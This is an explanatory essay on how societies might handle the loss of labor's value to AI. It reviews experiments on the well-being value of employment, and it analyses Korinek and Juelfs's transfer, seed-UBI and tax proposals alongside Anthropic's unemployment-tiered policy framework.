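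Comparisons of people with and without jobs don't separate the effect of work from the effects of money and of whatever made some people lose their jobs. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, did so in an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who can't legally take jobs there. The researchers randomly assigned 149 blocks of the camps to one of three groups for eight weeks. In 83 blocks, participants recorded their neighbors' activities for about two and a half hours a day, three days a week, and earned 450 taka ($5.30) a week. In 33 blocks, participants received the same amount for answering a short weekly survey. In the other 33, they received 50 taka for the survey.

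Work raised an index of psychological and social well-being by 0.21 units compared with the last group. Cash alone raised it by 0.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The index combines standardized measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, sense of control and stability. Depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations among those who worked. Life satisfaction was the only measure that cash also improved.

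According to the published abstract of Hussam and colleagues, 66 percent of the workers would forgo cash payments to keep working temporarily for free. In the working paper, about 70 percent agreed to work another week without pay, and 55 percent did so even when it meant turning down 200 taka for a brief survey, an amount roughly equal to the average participant's savings.

In the model's terms, most of these people had an α above the threshold. But the threshold, v′(1)/x′(0), is low for people whose free time is worth little to them, and the refugees spent about eight hours a day napping, sitting idle or doing similar things. Their eagerness to work also isn't evidence of an internality, because they knew what the work was worth to them. By the subsidy formula, the experiment gives no reason to make anyone work, though it does give a reason to offer jobs. Hussam and colleagues point out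 that the participants could have organized a similar activity themselves but hadn't.

The experiment also gives some hints about why the work was valuable. Giving some workers a calendar of their working days made no difference, though this doesn't rule out a benefit from the structure of the job itself. Workers had few additional conversations. The clearest change was in how valuable people felt to their families, and it came almost entirely from men. Men's sense of their rank in the family rose with work and fell with cash, while women gained from both. This fits a society that expects men to be breadwinners. Hussam and colleagues warn against extrapolating their results to other places and kinds of work.

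The second experiment took place in a rich country, in Marienthal, Austria, where Marie Jahoda and colleagues had studied mass unemployment after the local factory closed in the Great Depression. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, evaluated a program that from 2020 to 2024 offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Most of the jobs were in a new social enterprise that did gardening, carpentry, childcare and other local work. Participation was voluntary, but nobody who was offered a job after the preparatory training refused it.

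Kasy and Lehner sorted the first 62 participants into pairs of similar people and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months earlier. In February 2021, when only the early group had begun work, they compared the two groups on scales from 0 to 1. About 20 people in each group answered the survey. General well-being was 0.15 higher in the early group. An index of the benefits of work, based on Jahoda's ideas, was 0.108 higher, with the following components:

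| Benefit of work | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Less financial strain | 0.199 | 0.003 |
| Social recognition | 0.138 | 0.029 |
| Activity | 0.111 | 0.057 |
| Social interaction | 0.085 | 0.123 |
| Collective purpose | 0.063 | 0.157 |
| Time structure | 0.050 | 0.173 |

The early group spent only about half its days in employment, so the effect of having a job may be twice as large. A year later, participants still scored 0.13 higher on the index than similar unemployed people in other towns.

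The largest gain is, unsurprisingly, financial, since the program also raised incomes by about €390 a month. Without the financial component, the average gain falls from 0.108 to about 0.09. But the extra money may have improved the other components too, and no group received the same amount without a job. Unlike the experiment in Bangladesh, the Marienthal experiment therefore can't separate the value of work from the value of pay. Its evidence is also weakest on purpose and structure, the benefits people most often fear losing, where the gains are small and could be due to chance.

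### Would it hurt less if nobody worked?

Both experiments offered work to people who lacked it in societies that value it. Unemployed people suffer partly because they fall short of what others expect. According to Chan and colleagues, unemployed people's daily mood often holds steady while their satisfaction with their lives declines, as one would expect if they were judging themselves by a standard they can't meet. That standard might change if few people worked.

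But having many others in the same position may not be enough. In Marienthal in the 1930s, most people had lost their jobs together, and the consequences were still devastating. Regular work is also rare in the Rohingya camps, and the refugees wanted it badly. Both communities were poor, however, and the refugees had fled massacres, so neither shows how people would live without work if they had plenty of money.

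People with money mostly work. Most lottery winners in Chan and colleagues' review keep their jobs even after large wins, and many citizens of the Gulf states have well-paid government jobs. Financially dependent spouses come closer to a life without paid work, and their well-being depends mostly on whether that life suits them and they chose it. But many of them raise children or run a household. The review includes no group that is rich, of working age and part of a society where hardly anyone works.

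Korinek is optimistic about such a society. He told Pethokoukis in 2022 that work as a source of meaning is "largely a social construct", which arose because people had to work to survive. He expects most people to adapt, especially the young, if their material needs are met. He compares this to the shift away from farming. Some people once predicted great psychological and moral harm if most of the population stopped growing its own food, but today only 2 percent work on farms and we think we are better off. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the people who left farming went into other jobs, and finding meaning in different work is easier than finding it without any.

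In *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), a brief for the network Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, Kasy and Lehner argue that a basic income provides money, autonomy and safety but doesn't by itself provide meaning, social inclusion, status or time structure. They want both a basic income for everyone and guaranteed jobs, and they think the jobs would matter most to the long-term unemployed. They also argue that work requirements can only make people worse off, since they take away a choice. That argument rules out internalities by assuming that people choose well for themselves. A voluntary job offer doesn't take away a choice, but it does cost public money. Kasy and Lehner estimate that the Marienthal program cost the public about €220 per participant a month and raised incomes by €153, so its other benefits have to be worth the difference.

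Korinek and Kasy disagree less than it seems. A social construct can still hurt people who fail to live up to it, as it seems to have hurt the men in the Rohingya camps who received cash without work. Cash can also help people find meaning. Kasy and Lehner report that recipients in a German basic income trial felt a stronger sense of purpose. It is unclear how quickly the norm would fade, but Korinek and Juelfs think it may take a new generation, and they would support jobs for those who want them in the meantime.

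The planner's schedule makes this harder because it phases out work starting with the least productive workers. Chan and colleagues expect the norm to persist when some people lose their work and others keep it, and the first people to stop would live among neighbors who still had jobs, much as the unemployed do today.

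## What do Korinek and Juelfs recommend for the transition?

Korinek and Juelfs begin their policy analysis with the fact that nobody sells insurance against the long-run loss of labor's value. If markets were complete, so that people could insure against every risk, those who gained from the machines would compensate those who lost, and the result would match the utilitarian planner's first-best. But people would have to buy the insurance before anyone knew who would lose. Korinek and Juelfs illustrate this with Adam and Eve, who would have had to insure all their descendants. Such markets don't exist, largely because insurers know too little about people and because insured people have less reason to earn.

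Without insurance, people depend on their wages and on what they own. The median American family's net worth equals only about two years of income, and 47 percent of families have no money in the stock market. If labor became redundant in a pure free-market economy, most people would soon be unable to feed themselves. Korinek and Juelfs call this outcome "incredibly cruel" but note that it would still be efficient in the economist's sense, since a planner who gave no weight to the people who starve would choose it.

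Korinek and Juelfs want social insurance, a term they use for all transfers as well as services such as health care, to make up for lost earnings. Its form should depend on how much people can still earn.

### Transfers while wages still matter

As long as most people can live on their wages, Korinek and Juelfs would keep targeted benefits, which direct scarce money to those who need it most, and increase transfers to workers whose wages fall. They would stop making benefits conditional on work, since a work requirement helps only if people's own choices about work go wrong.

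They also argue that transfers raise wages. People with more non-labor income work less, labor becomes scarcer, and employers have to pay more for it. This is the paper's Proposition 5. Suppose everyone is alike and consumes what they produce plus some extra income, T. They work until

F_ℓ × u′(c − c₀) = v′(1 − ℓ),

where the left side is the value of what a little more work would buy and the right side is the value of the leisure it would cost. A higher T raises consumption, c, and so lowers u′, and people cut their working time, ℓ. The wage changes by

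dF_ℓ = F_ℓℓ × dℓ,

where F_ℓℓ is the change in labor's marginal product as people work more. With diminishing returns F_ℓℓ is negative. Since dℓ is negative too, the wage rises.

Korinek and Juelfs describe a "multiplier effect" on workers' income, but the proposition covers only the wage rate, and total pay can fall even when the wage rises. For example, if welfare is ln(c − 10) + ln(1 − ℓ) and labor produces 40√ℓ, people with no extra income work 44 percent of the time at a wage of 30. An extra income of 20 raises the wage to 40 but cuts working time to 25 percent, so their total pay falls from 13.3 to 10. Higher wages also come partly at the expense of capital owners, which Korinek and Juelfs think may help explain why cutting benefits appeals to capitalists.

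The effect disappears if F_ℓℓ is zero, and this is roughly what happens when machines replace workers at a fixed ratio. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes output after AGI as

Y = A × F(K, L + M),

where A is the level of technology, K is traditional capital, L is labor and M is the stock of machines that can do human work. If people withdraw ten units of labor and firms can add ten units of machines at an unchanged price, L + M stays the same and so does the wage. Some effect remains while machines are in short supply, but it lasts only until firms have built more. So transfers can support wages during labor-saving progress, but they can't prevent strong redundancy.

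### Steering technology

Korinek and Juelfs also want to steer innovation toward technologies that use labor. Taxes and benefits have costs, so it can be worth giving up a little output for a technology that pays poor workers better. The first small step away from the most productive technology barely reduces output but benefits those workers substantially. If the government could redistribute income at no cost, it would choose the most productive technology and share the proceeds.

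In an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek contrasts self-driving vehicles, which could eliminate millions of jobs and offer the drivers little in return, with augmented-reality devices, which could guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks. He suggests lowering taxes on labor, considering effects on workers when awarding research grants, and giving employees a say in which technologies their companies adopt.

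In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that the benefits of steering at first increase as technology devalues labor, but decline beyond a critical threshold, after which the best policy shifts toward redistribution. The benefits must eventually decline because a wage rise adds less to workers' income when wages are a smaller share of national income. A 10 percent rise in all wages gives workers an extra 6 percent of national income when the labor share is 60 percent, but only 1 percent when it is 10 percent. Past the threshold, Korinek and Stiglitz would steer progress directly toward human well-being. This refines the 2022 paper more than it contradicts it, since Korinek and Juelfs recommended steering only while labor income played an important role.

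### A small basic income that grows

Alongside targeted benefits, Korinek and Juelfs would set up a modest UBI now. To make it grow when people need it, they would index it to non-labor income. Suppose, as an illustration, that the UBI pays out 5 percent of non-labor income:

| | National income | Labor share | Labor income | Non-labor income | Total UBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 | 2 |
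| Output doubles, labor share halves | 200 | 30% | 60 | 140 | 7 |
| Labor share halves without growth | 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 | 3.5 |

In the second row, national income doubles and the UBI grows to three and a half times its original size. Korinek and Juelfs call this an "excellent social insurance mechanism", but in the last row workers lose 30 and the UBI rises by only 1.5, a twentieth of their loss. If national income is $80,000 a person, a 5 percent rate pays $1,600 a year at today's labor share and $4,000 if labor income disappears. Even then, national income would have to triple for the payment to reach $12,000. Unless growth is very fast, legislators would have to raise the rate, and the UBI would no longer scale up automatically.

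Korinek (2023) repeated the proposal in a statement to the US Senate, *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*. He called it a "seed UBI", which would pay only a nominal amount at first but put the payment system in place. The government could also use the system in recessions and natural disasters. He wanted a policy that would work in three scenarios, each of which he gave at least a 10 percent probability: AI resembles earlier technologies, reaches human level in 20 years, or reaches it within five.

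Korinek's later comments sound less favorable. In an interview with Barbara DeLollis of Harvard Business School, public by June 2025, he said that right now "we don't need or want" something like a UBI, because it would be hugely expensive and discourage work in an economy that relies on labor. The transcript is in the Singju Post's *The $100 Trillion Question*. These comments don't conflict with starting with a small UBI, since neither objection has much force against a nominal payment. He had already told the Senate that a significant UBI was not desirable under the current system. In his article on steering, which draws on his research with Stiglitz, he still offers a seed income as one solution.

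Korinek's reasoning about work has changed more. In 2022 he and Juelfs wrote that it is not inefficient for someone to stop working because of a UBI, since this shows that the work wasn't worthwhile to them. That is true only if workers keep everything they produce. Someone who produces 100 and pays 30 in tax will stop working if their leisure is worth more than 70 to them, but society loses the full 100 in output. The remark to DeLollis is therefore the better guide as long as governments tax labor heavily. The 2022 argument becomes stronger as other taxes replace those on wages.

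### Cost, work and politics

Korinek and Juelfs estimate that paying every American $1,000 a month would have used almost all federal revenue in 2022. Ryan Bourne, an economic policy expert at the libertarian Cato Institute, told Semafor in April 2026 that the payments would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half the federal budget. Both figures are gross costs. The net cost would be lower because many households would pay back some or all of the money in higher taxes, but the government would still have to collect those taxes.

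Korinek and Juelfs expect redistribution to become easier because machines that replace labor could speed up growth by orders of magnitude. Ordinary growth would help much less. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) study a scenario in which AI raises annual productivity growth by half a percentage point and all incomes rise in proportion. A boom of that size wouldn't pay for a large UBI, because after 30 years federal revenue is only 0.14 percent of GDP higher than it would otherwise have been, and federal debt still rises from 101 percent of GDP today to about 136 percent, compared with 175 percent without the boom.

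According to Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, AI would have to be about five to six times as productive as existing automation before its profits could fund a UBI of 11 percent of GDP without additional taxes.

Bourne also points to American trials in which recipients worked less and had more leisure, with little evidence of better entrepreneurship or lasting gains in mental health. In the best known trial, the research organization OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month. The reduction was modest, but the payments were temporary and came from outside the local economy, so the trial didn't test a permanent UBI or the taxes to fund it. It was also too small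 to show whether scarcer labor would raise wages.

Awal and Hashmi (2025) model the American economy with the taxes needed to fund a UBI. In their model, a UBI of $10,000 a year requires a 43 percent proportional increase in income taxes and lowers overall welfare by the equivalent of 6.2 percent of consumption, even though workers and retirees gain. Much of the loss comes from entrepreneurs investing less. The model describes today's economy, so it supports Korinek's view that a large UBI would be premature. The effect on investment could matter even more in an economy that gets most of its income from machines.

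Bourne mainly objects that it seems "fruitless" to debate an unaffordable entitlement for a catastrophe nobody has yet seen. He expects comparative advantage to keep people in work, though that alone doesn't guarantee a wage above subsistence. His criticism of cost doesn't apply to a seed UBI, but few people may defend a very small payment to rich and poor alike. Korinek and Juelfs themselves report that President Nixon's plan for a form of basic income failed over concerns that it was poorly targeted. They don't explain why future legislators would let the index keep raising payments once they became expensive.

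Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, proposed a different way to prepare while running for Congress. His AI Dividend would pay nothing until certain economic triggers were met. This avoids early costs but makes the choice of trigger critical.

### Unemployment as a trigger

Anthropic (2026), which develops the AI model Claude, published a policy framework in June that ties its recommendations mainly to the unemployment rate. If unemployment is about 5 percent, Anthropic recommends wage insurance, training, and investment accounts for every American, partly funded with shares in AI companies. At about 10 percent, it would expand unemployment insurance and support regulation to slow displacement. It lists a UBI only as a candidate for the third tier, in which unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, and is not yet ready to advocate specific policies for that case.

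The scenarios for 2030 by Korinek and colleagues show how Anthropic's tiers differ from the indexed UBI. In the substantial scenario, unemployment is 4.6 percent, which leaves the country in the first tier. But non-labor income is about 19 percent higher than without AI, so the indexed UBI would be about 19 percent higher too. In the extreme scenario, the UBI would be about 81 percent higher, while unemployment of 11.9 percent would still be too low for the third tier.

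The unemployment rate alone would not show a fall in wages, so Anthropic also wants governments to track wages and the labor share. A benefit indexed to non-labor income would shrink in an ordinary recession, because profits fall just as more people need help. Unemployment insurance pays out more in a recession, so a government would want both.

Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it would have to pay some of the taxes under discussion, though it writes that it is willing to pay its "fair share". Korinek has held an unpaid position on the company's Economic Advisory Council. He and Lockwood disclose this in their tax paper and state that Anthropic had no input into their analysis. Korinek also lists the Anthropic Institute as an affiliation in the slides of his June 2026 lecture, where he states that the views are his own. Anthropic's framework cites three of his papers, so any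 agreement with him is not independent support.

Korinek and Juelfs would keep paid work available to those who want it during the transition, while people still depend on jobs for more than money. The gains in well-being from voluntary jobs in Marienthal support this policy. Anthropic would also keep paid work available, by spending part of any surplus from AI on work in fields such as education and health care, which are already short of staff. It warns that some of its early measures could do harm in a lasting restructuring, because they strengthen the link between income and employment.

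### Income and taxes once labor is redundant

Korinek and Juelfs recommend a full UBI once almost everyone needs support, because testing who needs it would then serve little purpose. A full UBI also avoids the stigma of income tests and the difficulty of measuring each person's capital income.

Widely held capital could serve the same purpose. Korinek and Juelfs cite a 2021 proposal by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to make large corporations give shares to a public fund that pays every citizen an annual dividend. Everyone would then gain from growth, much as they would with the missing insurance, but they would also lose when share prices fell. If each person instead owned an account outright, later governments would find it harder to take the income away than with a public fund or a UBI. But some people would spend or lose their capital and need help again, whereas a UBI would keep paying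 them.

Either way, the money has to come from something other than labor. Sablik quotes Korinek as saying that labor now provides about two thirds of income and probably more than two thirds of tax revenue. Korinek and Juelfs recommend taxing land, because a tax can't reduce the amount of land. This would work especially well if machines competed with people for land and made landowners rich. They also recommend taxing pollution and congestion, since there should be less of both.

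They also suggest taxing the winners of technological change. If the winners didn't expect their gains, a tax on those gains can't have discouraged them. But this works only once, because investors will expect the next such tax.

Korinek and Lockwood instead propose different taxes for two stages. When AI displaces labor, governments would mainly tax consumption, possibly at different rates for different goods. Later, autonomous AGI systems might produce most of the economy's value and use a growing share of its resources themselves. Human consumption would then be too small a tax base, and governments would have to tax the AGI systems. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting timber, where cutting more today leaves fewer trees to grow. The best tax rate similarly depends on how much people value the present over the future.

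This is a reason to be careful with taxes on AI use, such as the tax on tokens (the units of text that language models process) that would help fund Bores's dividend. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, distinguish final services from productive investment. A token tax on someone who chats with an AI for fun taxes consumption, but the same tax on a company that uses AI to design a factory makes investment more expensive and reduces future output.

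### Sharing across borders

A planner who counts everyone equally would ignore national borders, and Korinek and Juelfs accept that a truly universal income would have to include everyone in the world. They calculate that paying $100 a year to each of the 7.9 billion people alive at the time would cost $790 billion. That was about as much as the ten most profitable companies earned in 2021, or what the world's billionaires would have earned from a 6 percent return on their wealth. At 27 cents a day, the payment would make a significant difference only to the very poorest.

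Besides raising the money, somebody would have to keep a register of recipients, prevent fraud and reach people under autocratic governments, perhaps with goods instead of cash. Anthropic cites an estimate that only 52 percent of the world's population has any social protection.

No international institution can currently raise large sums, so Korinek and Juelfs rely on philanthropy and development aid from the companies and countries that gain most. This is the weakest part of their plan. People who lose their wages may still be able to vote for a share of what machines produce in their own country, but people elsewhere cannot. A poor country whose workers lost their export jobs to foreign machines could tax its own land and consumption, but not the machines' owners abroad.
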